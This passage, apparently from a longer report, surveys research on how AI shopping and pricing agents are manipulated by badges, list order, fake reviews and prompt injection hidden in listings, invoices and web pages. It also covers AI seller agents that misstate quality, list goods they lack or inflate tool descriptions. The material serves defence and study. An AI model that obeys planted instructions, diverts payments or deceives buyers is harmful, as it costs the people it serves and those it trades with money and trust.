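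The ranking of the cues is more reliable than the exact percentages. Rewording the question moved GPT-4o's results for the strongest cues by up to about 8 points, and the 10,000-customer claim was worth from 10 to more than 26 percent, depending on the headphones. A seller can still use such tests to choose its wording. Buecheler and colleagues tried nine cues on each of five products, then tested the best again. Its price-equivalent in the new test was 13 points above the average of the nine.

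### Badges and places on the results page

Sellers write their own descriptions, but the marketplace usually awards the badges and decides the order of the results. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES to measure how badges and order affect a model's choice. It showed a model eight products in two rows of four and asked it to buy one for a typical person. Between trials, the researchers shuffled the positions, changed prices and ratings, and assigned tags at random. They tested three models that were current in 2025.

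The table shows their estimates of how each change would affect a product that a model otherwise chooses 10 percent of the time. The row for position follows from their published coefficients.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add 0.1 to the star rating | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
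| Add an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price rise that would cancel the badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |

The last row comes from dividing the badge's effect by the effect of price. For Claude Sonnet 4, the two effects are 1.060 and 1.623. Because the model responds to the logarithm of price, the seller could multiply its price by *e*^(1.060 / 1.623) = 1.92 without losing sales. This is far above any price-equivalent that GPT-4o showed for headphones, probably because the products in ACES also differed in brand and features. In a matched pair, price is the only other difference, so a small change in it matters more.

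The "Sponsored" tag lowers a product's chances of being chosen, but an advertisement can still be worth paying for because it also buys a better position. By the same estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the 10 percent product about 25 percent of the time if that product moved to the top row and carried the tag.

All three models favoured the top row but differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had favoured the bottom row, so the value of a position can change when a company updates its model. Order still mattered when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain text list. Telling the model to ignore position barely reduced the effect. Adding an instruction to put price first made the badge count for less, but some of the position effect remained.

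Sellers can also gain from small changes to their text. The researchers gave another model the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. Sales did not change significantly in three quarters of the product and model combinations, but the gains in the rest were large, including 21.8 percentage points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 as the buyer.

Order bias persists in newer models, but its direction varies. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had models choose between two software tools for a task such as sending email. When the two listings were identical, GPT-5.4 mini and nano chose the first about 86 percent of the time. In an earlier, exploratory test with two neutral listings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first 21 percent of the time.

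A habit like this costs the buyer little if a small price difference overrides it. Buecheler and colleagues measured the effect of the first position in the same way as that of a sales phrase, using identical products with no cue. Being listed first was worth 1.0 percent of the price with GPT-4o and 1.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 14 percent with GPT-4o mini and more than 80 percent with Nova Micro.

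Some models choose almost entirely by list order. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels and repeated each choice with the options swapped. Five small or older models picked the first option between 88 and 100 percent of the time, regardless of the hotel. A booking site that knew a customer's agent used one of these models could sell it almost any room by listing that room first.

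The other 23 models responded to the hotels themselves, but they weighed price and reviews differently. Given the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Even within one family, the amount a model would pay for one more point of review score, out of ten, ranged from $107 for GPT-5.4 to $500 for GPT-5.4 nano. A hotel that can tell which model is shopping could therefore truthfully advertise its low price to one and its reviews to another.

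An agent's owner can remove much of the order bias by running each comparison twice, the second time with the options in reverse order. If the answer changes, the model doesn't consistently favor either option, and the software can take the cheaper offer. Reversing the order doesn't remove the effect of badges and phrases, because they stay with the product in either position.

### When a badge is real information

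A best-seller badge can give a buyer useful information. If 10,000 people bought a pair of headphones, the product probably works, and someone who knows nothing else about it has reason to pay a little more. A positive price-equivalent therefore doesn't prove that a model made a mistake. The ACES results don't settle whether it did, because the models couldn't know that the researchers had assigned the "Overall Pick" badge at random, and on a real site the badge might reflect low return rates.

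To isolate bias, an experiment has to change the wording while keeping the facts the same. The last cue in the headphone table does this, since saying that nine in ten buyers keep a product is equivalent to saying that one in ten return it. GPT-4o still accepted a price 22.3 percent higher for the favourable version. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 7.6 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B showed no preference between the two versions. GPT-4o didn't react to every rewording, however, and treated "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers" the same.

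Other results suggest that models treat some cues as evidence. For GPT-4o, a recommendation from "audio experts" was worth only 1.9 percent on a coffee machine, while one from "coffee experts" was worth 21.6 percent, so the model evidently considered whether the experts were relevant. But 21.6 percent is a large premium for a recommendation that named no expert and gave the model nothing to check.

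Wang separated the two more directly by comparing empty praise with checkable facts. The praise used phrases such as "a world-class weather forecast tool", with no numbers or mention of what the tool could do. Four such phrases together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points with GPT-5.4 nano and 43 with GPT-5.4 mini. A checkable specification, such as the forecast's resolution, had about the same effect as a single superlative.

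Wang also added the praise to tools that could not do the job. In one task, the file was 300 megabytes and the praised tool accepted at most 5. Across four tasks with numerical limits like this, praise raised the share of trials in which nano chose the inadequate tool from 16 to 51 percent. On the two of these tasks that mini attempted, its share rose from 0 to 21 percent. The limits were on the page, so the praise gave the models no good reason to choose these tools. Neither model chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, perhaps because spotting that requires no arithmetic. Wang separated the numerical tasks from the region and language tasks after seeing the data, so the difference between them is less certain than the overall effect of praise.

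Removing the praise worked better than warning the model about it. When an ordinary description included praise, nano chose the capable tool in 49 percent of trials. That rose to 84 percent without the praise and to 88 percent when the listing showed only structured fields, such as a maximum file size, so most of the gain came from removing the praise. In Wang's exploratory tests, a "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models. A general warning that some tools came from commercial partners had a clear effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

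In shopping tests, popularity claims can also lead models to choose the wrong product. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 percent across all the models tested.

People respond to the same cues, but much less than models do. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 30 people and 17 models, including GPT-5, the same pairs of products from a test shop. Phrases such as "This product is a best seller!" changed people's likelihood of choosing a product by about 10 percentage points, and viewing order changed it by 4. Among the models, the largest effects of cues, order, price and ratings exceeded 90 points. A seller can therefore gain more from the same sentence when a model reads it. The gap does not measure the models' error, because people may give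 a badge too little weight.

### A simulated market of buying and selling agents

In most of these tests, a model chose once from a fixed set of options. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a market in which models also had to find sellers, question them and wait for offers. It had 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, which traded restaurant meals in one version and home repairs in another. All the data were synthetic.

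Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and one that missed any requirement was worth nothing. For example, if a customer wants live music and a dish that costs $11 on average, a purchase that provides both is worth $22. The customer gains $12 if the agent pays $10 for the dish at a restaurant with live music, but loses $9 if the agent pays $9 for it at a restaurant without music.

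The best agents came close to the ideal result when they chose from the three most suitable businesses. But when the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain from restaurant meals fell by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 44 percent with GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting and 4 percent with GPT-4o. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw.

To test manipulation, the researchers compared six versions of a business's description. One was honest. Three used familiar sales tactics: one listed fake credentials, one used invented reviews and popularity claims, and one warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The other two contained prompt injections. The basic injection was disguised as a system instruction to always choose this business, and the strong one added a fake emergency and invented scandals about competitors.

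| Customer's model | Fake credentials, popularity claims and scare stories | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The strong version diverted some payments |
| GPT-4o | Some payments diverted | All payments diverted |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b | Fake credentials and popularity claims diverted payments | All payments diverted |
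| Qwen3-14b | Too few completed purchases to judge | Too few completed purchases to judge |

The finding that injection redirected every payment comes from Microsoft's summary page for the *Magentic Marketplace* project. The injections were crude, and text adapted to a particular model might have worked better against the models that resisted.

Every model that completed purchases usually accepted the first offer it received, a bias that sellers could exploit without deception. First offers won between 60 and 100 percent of the time, while third offers often won close to 0 percent. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times in most cases. GPT-4.1, the least affected model, chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent in the home-repair market. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every manipulation, took the first offer 93 percent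 of the time in one of the tests Microsoft charted.

Suppose the café chain's agent asks two suppliers for a price. The first supplier's automated system quotes $52 a carton within two seconds. The second supplier quotes $48 ten minutes later. An agent that accepts the first offer pays $4 too much per carton, or $576 a year on 144 cartons. The first supplier wins the sale by replying faster, without saying anything false. The chain can prevent this by having its software collect offers until a deadline before comparing them.

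Later experiments used different set-ups, so they do not directly show how newer models would perform in this market. Their results are mixed. Most of the sales phrases in the headphone test cost Claude Sonnet 4.6 little money, while praise easily swayed GPT-5.4 mini and nano. In a task other than shopping, *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* found that prestigious affiliations cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by up to 32.5 percent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all since released stronger models.

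### One gloomy sentence in a price feed

Presentation also affects agents that set prices. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) simulated markets in which two or three firms sold similar products for 300 rounds and a language model set each firm's price. An attacker could change how market data appeared to one firm's model, but could not give that model instructions. The attacker might write a rival's price as "147 cents" instead of "1.47", list the firms in a different order, or add a line such as "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand."

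Demand never changed in these markets, and the model already had the figures that determined it. The gloomy line therefore told it nothing it could use. Yet in markets with two firms, it reduced GPT-4o's index of profits from 0.61 to −1.88. The index is

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so 0 means normal competition and 1 means that the firms earn as much as if they set prices together. With the costs and demand in this simulation, profit disappears at about −1.95. GPT-4o's firms were therefore left with about 3 percent of their usual profit. The open model Gemma 9B fell to −3.84, which means that its firms were selling at a loss.

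Changes to number formats and order had smaller and less consistent effects. They raised profits with Llama 8B and lowered them with GPT-4o mini, and results often varied widely between runs. Neutral sentences put in the same place as the gloomy one did much less damage in all three models tested this way, so the extra text alone does not explain the gloomy line's effect.

Larger models were not reliably safer. In four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from smallest to largest, the gloomy line shifted the index by 0.72, 1.39, 0.45 and 0.35. In Llama 70B, it shifted the index by 1.88, more than in a Qwen model a tenth of that size.

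The attacking rival in this scenario would lose money too. When the target cut its price in a two-firm market, the other firm cut its own by 83 to 99 percent as much. A rival might accept that loss if it hoped to drive the target out of business. A large customer has a simpler motive, because both firms' prices fall. A buyer that can get a pessimistic comment into its suppliers' market news could get a discount from all of them at once.

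Lee and Park tested two defences. The first is a filter that deletes commentary labelled as a market signal and converts some number formats back to the standard one. The second adds an instruction for the model to stay within price limits and corrects any answer outside them. The price must cover the cost of $1.00, stay below $2.50 and change by no more than 15 percent from one round to the next. The table converts the results for three commercial models into average profit as a share of what the firms earned with no attack and no defence.

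| Model | Gloomy line, no defence | With the filter | With price limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 79% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 101% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 95% | 32% |

The filter worked well mainly because it removed the line that contained the attack. It finds that line by its label, so an attacker could get past it by putting the same sentence in another field. The filter would also delete an honest report that demand was falling, which a real firm would want to see.

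The price limits prevented the target from selling below cost, but they did not stop its price from falling towards cost. If it falls 15 percent a round, a price of $1.90 can reach the $1.00 minimum in four rounds. With Claude Haiku 4.5, profits were lower with the limits than with no defence.

The gloomy line did not affect a simple program that calculated the best price from costs and demand, because the line was not among its inputs. A firm with reliable demand figures could use such a program. But if demand is changing in ways the firm's data do not yet show, the firm has a reason to read market news and then has to decide which reports to believe.

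## False quality claims and rigged ratings

A purchasing agent can compare prices before it pays, but it usually finds out whether the goods match their description only after they arrive. Until then it relies on the seller's claims and other buyers' ratings. Sellers can make false claims, and they can earn or buy good ratings and then ship worse goods.

### When quality shows only after payment

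*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market built to study this problem. A good item costs the seller $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A poor item costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. Buyers see only the quality that the seller advertises before they pay.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
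|---|---|---|
| Sells a good item as good | $4 | $4 |
| Sells a poor item as poor | $1 | $1 |
| Sells a poor item as good | $6 | −$4 |

If a share *q* of the items advertised as good really are good, the buyer's average gain from paying $8 is

4*q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 8*q* − 4 dollars

This is positive only if more than half of the claims are true. If fewer are true, a careful buyer stops paying $8 for anything. Honest sellers of good items then lose their customers along with the cheats, and only poor items at $3 remain. George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970, using used cars as his example, and economists call the result a market for lemons.

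### Building a record and then cheating

Ratings are meant to prevent the collapse by making sellers who cheat lose later sales. In the table, cheating adds $2 to the profit on one item, while losing an honest sale costs $4. A seller that expects to lose one future sale each time it cheats therefore earns more by staying honest.

This deterrent stops working when a seller plans to leave the market, can start again under a new name, or can use a record earned on cheap goods to sell expensive ones. Suppose a new shop sells 200 packs of napkins at $1 below cost, and every buyer leaves five stars. It then sells ten refurbished espresso machines as new, making an extra $250 on each. The shop has spent $200 to build its record and gained $2,500 by exploiting it. Even if all ten buyers leave one star, the shop's average is still 4.81, so an agent that requires at least 4.8 stars would buy an eleventh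 machine.

Sellers on real marketplaces may behave this way too. Lei and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, which found that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44 percent before they left the site. But some of those sellers may have left because of the bad feedback.

### Seller agents in TruthMarketTwin

Lei and colleagues ran their market five times, for ten rounds each time, with ten sellers and ten buyers that all used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They told the sellers to maximise profit. They did not tell them to cheat, but they did say that a seller could advertise any quality, and how much profit it would make by selling a poor item as a good one. The experiment therefore tested whether the models would use an opportunity that the researchers had pointed out.

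In an average run, 45.8 of the 357 items sold, or 13 percent, were poor items advertised as good. The paper also gives a count of 131.6 such listings per run, or 26 percent of all listings, so the true rate is uncertain.

In every round, the researchers also asked the sellers what they would do in hypothetical situations. When asked to imagine that this was the last round and their reputation was about to disappear, every seller chose to switch to low quality. For the opening round, when buyers have no history to check, 43 percent of the answers favoured selling low quality. Sellers chose to take a new identity to erase bad reviews in 63 percent of answers. These answers are weaker evidence than the sales because the sellers had to choose between two options worded by the researchers.

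The sellers cheated much less than their incentives favoured. The buyers had more than enough money to buy all the goods, and they did, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. A seller's budget of $18 a round paid for four good items, which earned $16, or nine poor ones, which earned $54 if sold as good. GPT-4o may have held back out of honesty, or it may not have worked out that cheating earned more.

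In a second version of the market, a seller could back its claim with a deposit of $8 for an item advertised as good. A buyer who received a poor item could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. If buyers challenge false claims with probability *p*, a seller who cheats earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once *p* exceeds one in four.

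With deposits available, false sales fell to 14 of 462 per run, or 3 percent. Buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485, and sellers' profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625. Those totals are exactly what the sales would have produced if no seller had lost a deposit, so the sellers who still cheated must have offered no deposit or had buyers who never challenged them. Deposits made little difference after the researchers told sellers that rivals were cutting prices. There were then 8.0 false sales per run with deposits and 9.8 without.

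### Exaggerated descriptions of real tools

The goods in TruthMarketTwin existed only as numbers. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used real software tools, ten that collect data from Amazon and ten that collect it from Instagram. They first ran each tool on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 12 facts, such as a price or a bestseller rank, it returned, so they knew which tools could answer each of the 360 possible questions about each site.

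A seller agent then rewrote each tool's description before each of 19 rounds. Its instructions were to get its tool selected more often, with no mention of honesty or exaggeration. The agent could see a sample of its tool's output, the rival descriptions and how often buyers had picked each tool. Buyer agents saw only the descriptions and chose one tool for each question. The market was simulated, and the researchers did not publish the new descriptions.

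The table gives the results for Amazon, averaged over the last five rounds. False claims are given per description, and the ranges cover the two models that acted as buyers.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Claims missing from the seller's own sample | Claims the tool failed to deliver for most products | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools' vendors, at the start | 0.5 | 0.4 | 87–89% |
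| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 91–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5–0.7 | 1.1 | 83–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6 | 1.2–1.3 | 87–90% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 1.5–1.8 | 89–94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.1–4.9 | 5.1–6.2 | 29–31% |

When four of the five models wrote the descriptions, about one claim in five had no support in the seller's own sample. These unsupported claims shifted sales between sellers but did buyers little harm, because the sellers had also listed more of what their tools really did, which made it easier to pick a suitable one. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the descriptions, one buyer model ended up choosing the most capable Amazon tool 90 percent of the time, and the other chose it 8 percent of the time.

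Gemini 3.8 Flash's sellers had no support for more than half of their claims. They copied the most popular descriptions until the tools sounded alike, and the buyers mostly picked whichever tool was listed first. Because the order was random, the buyers answered barely more than the 28 percent of questions they would have answered by picking at random. On Instagram, their success rate fell from 74–80 percent to 40 percent.

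One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details that could not answer any of the questions. Once Gemini described it as a product-data tool, it received up to 53 of the 360 choices in a round. Gemini twice returned to an accurate description, and each time the tool received no choices until Gemini copied rival tools' descriptions again.

In a shorter test, adding one sentence to the Gemini sellers' instructions, telling them to claim only what their tool returned, raised buyers' success from 41 to 94 percent. But the seller's owner writes those instructions and may earn more by leaving that sentence out. The buyers in this market also had no ratings or usage records to consult. A real marketplace could show what each tool returned in the past, which would make many of the false claims easy to spot.

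### Phantom listings and overstated condition

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace in which sellers could offer items they did not have. In each of three markets, 100 agents traded items drawn from a public eBay sample for 30 simulated days. The researchers then had one of five models control 20 of the agents for another week, and repeated that week under different instructions.

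The ordinary instructions required agents to list only items they owned and to describe their condition truthfully. In the attack runs, the 20 agents also had instructions to get money out of other traders, for example by listing items they did not own. The table combines results from all five models and all three markets.

| | Ordinary runs | Told to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to overstate an item's condition | 9 | 1,056 |
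| Phantom listings that reached the marketplace | 34 | 233 |
| Agreed sales completed with an unavailable item or an overstated condition | 15.4% | 33.4% |
| Average weekly earnings per agent | $20 | $33 |

In the ordinary runs, agents rarely lied about an item's condition or invented stock. They more often promised one item to several buyers, and all five models did this. Attempts at such double sales rose from 71 to 107 when the researchers gave the agents sales targets and deadlines. The simulated platform did not reserve an item when its seller accepted an offer. A real platform could prevent many double sales by reserving the item at that point.

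When ordered to attack, GPT-5.4 tried to overstate items' condition 677 times, up from 2, and 55 percent of its agreed sales were completed with an item that was unavailable or whose condition was overstated. For GPT-5.5, that share rose only from 13 to 16 percent.

Most of the extra earnings came from items the sellers had never held. Wang and colleagues recalculated the results assuming that any inspection before payment would reveal the problem and that the buyer would refuse the item. Average earnings were then $17.65 in the ordinary runs and $18.18 in the attack runs, so sellers gained almost nothing by attacking. However, real inspections miss some defects, and a buyer cannot inspect a shipped item before it arrives.

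### What fake reviews cost and how common they are

The ratings in TruthMarketTwin came from agents that had bought the goods, but sellers on real shopping sites can also pay for ratings. *Five Stars Only*, Osborne's (2026) report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers who recruit reviewers on Facebook and offer them free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Specialised websites also sell reviews written by people or bots.

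In 2021 the British consumer group Which? found a website selling Amazon reviews for about £13 each, or £8,000 for a thousand. Many sellers instead have reviewers buy the product at full price and refund them after the review appears, as He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio described in *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022). The review then counts as a verified purchase, and the seller pays only the marketplace's fee and the cost of making and shipping the item.

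Research for the UK government, published in 2023, found that between 11 and 15 percent of reviews in three popular product categories on shopping sites were probably fake. This is the best recent estimate, but nobody can count fake reviews directly because the successful ones look genuine. Language models have since made them easier to write.

The number of reviews a seller needs depends on how many the product already has. If it has *n* reviews with an average of *r* stars, raising the average by *d* takes

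*n* × *d* / (5 − *r* − *d*) five-star reviews

A product with 100 reviews and an average of 4.3 stars needs 17 fake five-star reviews to reach 4.4, which would cost £221 at £13 each. A product with 5,000 reviews would need 834, costing nearly £11,000, so raising a rating this way is much cheaper for new products.

Allouah and colleagues estimated from their mock shop that an extra tenth of a star raises a product's share of an agent's choices from 10 percent to between 15 and 20 percent. If 1,000 such agents consider the product and the seller earns £10 on each sale, the £221 brings in an extra £500 at 15 percent, though sales on a real site could respond less.

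### How agents and people weigh ratings

Language models react to ratings far more strongly than people do. In the test shop that Cherep and colleagues built, paired products differed by at most 10 points on a 100-point rating scale. The higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 34 to 81 percentage points in 14 of the 17 models. Among 30 people who saw the same pairs, the effect was 5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

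Cherep and colleagues also cite a field experiment with real shoppers on the furniture site Wayfair, where an extra half star raised sales by only about 5 percent. The shoppers may have been right to react less, since customer ratings often match measured quality poorly.

A wider gap in ratings added little to the models' preference, so a seller needs only a slightly higher rating than its closest rival. Owners can reduce the effect by telling their agents how much ratings matter. When Cherep and colleagues told the models that the user cared little about other customers' opinions, the models relied more on price.

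### US and EU rules on fake reviews

The US FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect in October 2024. Among other things, it bans

- writing, selling or buying reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's existence or experience, including AI-generated ones,
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative,
- reviews by a company's managers or employees that do not disclose the connection, and
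- using groundless legal threats or intimidation to suppress bad reviews.

Star ratings without text also count as reviews, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If each review counted as a violation, the seller with 17 fake reviews would risk about $900,000, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that penalty would outweigh its profit in the example. But Osborne notes that many of those in the Canadian trade operate from abroad, where a regulator may never reach them.

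The FTC has begun to enforce the rule. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) reports that the agency sent warning letters to companies over practices such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. A lawsuit against Premium Home Service and a settlement with TruHeight followed, according to LexBlog's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026). In November 2026 the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle a wider set of FTC claims. Newsroom America says these included a claim that Shein suppressed negative reviews.

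The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews since May 2022. It also bars sites from saying that their reviews come from real customers unless they take reasonable steps to check, and requires them to tell shoppers whether and how they check. The US rule, by contrast, does not hold a site responsible merely for hosting other people's fake reviews.

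The FTC left a proposed ban on reusing reviews of one product to sell another out of its final rule. A seller can earn thousands of honest reviews for a good phone cable, then replace it with a worse product on the same page. The FTC can still treat this as deception under its general powers, as it did with the supplement maker The Bountiful Company in 2023. An agent would miss the switch if it read only the average rating, but it might notice that the reviews describe a different product if it read them too.

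## Instructions hidden in invoices, emails and web pages

If an agent reads the text of reviews and not just the average rating, a reviewer can write an instruction to buy from another seller, and the agent's language model may follow it. This is called prompt injection, and it also works in emails, invoices and web pages.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A language model receives everything as one sequence of text. The software around it joins the owner's instructions, the documents the agent has opened and a record of its earlier actions, and the model works out what to do next. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, write the next action of a shopping agent as

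*a*<sub>*t*</sub> = *A*(*x*, *o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *x* is the user's task, each *o* is something the agent has read, each earlier *a* is something it has done, and *A* is the agent. A supplier who emails the café chain writes one of the *o*'s. Both the email and the task go into the same function, so either can change what the agent does.

Developers put markers around each part of the model's input to show who wrote it, but the model reads the markers as text too. Training makes the model tend to give the owner's words more weight, though unusual wording can overcome this tendency. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by passing a customer's entry to the database strictly as data, whatever it contained, but language models have no equivalent setting.

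An agent also can't ignore every request in a document. An honest supplier's invoice may include a request to quote an order number or pay by the 30th, and a competent agent should do so. "Please use our new bank account" has the same form. Whether the agent should comply depends on what its owner would want, which it can't tell from the wording alone.

Attackers usually hide the instruction from people. They can use tiny or pale type, place the text beyond the edge of the page, put it in data fields that browsers don't display, or write it in characters that computers process but screens don't show. A model that reads the underlying file may still receive all of it.

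### An invoice's path from inbox to payment

Suppose the cup supplier emails the café chain a $600 invoice for 12 cartons at $50 each. In a heavily automated office, a language model might handle any of the following steps.

| Step | What the software does | What hidden text could try to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | Decides whether the email is safe | Make a fraudulent email pass as harmless |
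| Inbox assistant | Summarises the email and passes it on | Send the invoice to the payments team, or keep a warning out of the summary |
| Data entry | Copies the supplier, amount and bank account into fixed fields | Substitute a different amount or account from the one a person would see |
| Matching | Compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record | Make the model report that someone has already resolved a mismatch |
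| Approval | Shows a summary to a person or another model | Make the invoice look urgent or routine |
| Payment | Sends the money | Trigger a payment that nobody approved |
| Record-keeping | Saves the supplier's details for next time | Save a false bank account, which later honest invoices then use |

Hidden instructions have no effect on steps that ordinary software handles. A program that multiplies 12 by $50 and compares the result with the invoice can't follow an instruction in the footer. The danger arises when a model both reads the supplier's text and decides what happens next. It is greatest when one model handles every step, because the text it read in the inbox is still in its context when it uses the payment tool. Dividing the steps among several models doesn't remove the danger, since one model can include the instruction in its summary for the next.

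A false entry in the supplier records could do the most damage. The chain pays this supplier $7,200 a year, and every payment would go to the wrong account until the real supplier complained.

### The invoice campaign of 22 October 2026

Criminals have already targeted the inbox step. On 22 October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security observed a run of fake invoices for about $88,000 each (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). Most went to financial controllers, the managers who oversee a company's accounts. The emails impersonated a North American cybersecurity company and used the names of the recipient's chief executive or co-founders. They included an invented email thread and offered a 10 percent discount that would soon expire.

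Besides the material aimed at people, the emails contained an invisible instruction for any AI agent that read the same inbox. The instruction was to forward the message, with the invoice attached, to an address that looked like the company's accounts payable department. The attacker did not ask the agent to pay anything, but a clerk or an automated system that receives an invoice from the controller's mailbox may assume that the controller has approved it.

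Nobody has reported an agent that followed the hidden instructions, and Trent mentions no company that paid. When Sublime tested the emails on several models, some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified the attack and recommended reporting it.

Invoice fraud also works without injection. Microsoft (2026) describes more than a million emails in which the sender posed as companies' chief executives and asked their accounts payable staff to pay nearly $50,000. If one email in 100,000 had produced a payment, the sender would have collected about $500,000. Adding a hidden instruction takes almost no effort, so it would be worthwhile even if it improved those odds only slightly.

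### Other attempts outside the laboratory

Until recently, most hidden instructions in email targeted the mail filter. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote in June that almost all the injections Sublime had seen in real use were meant to make AI security tools judge an email harmless. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a September 2025 email, supposedly containing an invoice from Booking.com, with hidden text telling the model to classify it as benign. A researcher told IT Brew that they had found dozens of emails padded with tiny, innocent-looking text but had not seen the tactic work.

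Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that, by October 2026, the security company Barracuda was finding phishing emails written to manipulate both people and their AI assistants.

Invisible characters alone are poor evidence of prompt injection. Microsoft searched for them in email to find hidden instructions, and the number of matching messages jumped from about 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day, then stayed high on weekdays for about three months. But the messages Microsoft sampled contained no instructions to an AI. The senders were advertising business loans and had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that mail filters would not recognise those words.

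Google searched for injections in Common Crawl, a web archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. It looked for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the purpose of each match, and had people review the results. Malicious injections, which tried to steal data or delete files, increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so we can't tell how common they were. Most attempts were crude, and many looked like experiments or pranks.

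A seller has more use for an injected instruction for AI assistants to recommend its business over others. Google also found these, some apparently produced by automated marketing software, but classed them as search engine optimisation. The 32 percent figure therefore leaves out the kind of injection that a purchasing agent is most likely to encounter.

Some attackers use web pages to ask agents for money directly. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which the press covered in July 2026, describes a fake software documentation page. The attacker used it to tell AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and gave them a card payment link and a cryptocurrency address. The attacker put these instructions in off-screen text and in data fields meant for search engines. Keywords on the page helped it rank highly in searches.

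Zscaler tested the page on its own agent, which had a payment tool and no spending limit, in a closed environment without real money. The agent paid when running on four of the 26 models tested: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This shows that the attack can succeed, but not that it has earned any money. The cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier attacks. The page also asked human visitors to pay, so even a payment of the requested $3 could have come from a person.

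None of these investigations found a working company whose agent had lost money to hidden text. Some losses may not have been traced to hidden text, because a company that discovers a fraudulent payment may not check whether its agent had read an invisible instruction.

### Shopping agents that read planted reviews

Laboratory tests give a better idea of how often agents obey hidden instructions. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues built StakeBench, a set of attacks on agents that use a working copy of an online shop. The attackers could write only the reviews, star ratings and product details that ordinary reviewers and sellers can write, and could not alter the agent or the shop's software.

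The researchers wrote 13 indirect attacks, adapted each to 12 product categories and ran every version three times. This gave 468 runs for each of four combinations of agent and model. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Agent and model | Attack success rate | Runs that disrupted the user's own task |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser with GPT-5 | 42% | 23% |
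| NanoBrowser with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 37% |
| BrowserUse with GPT-5 | 53% | 19% |
| BrowserUse with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 45% |

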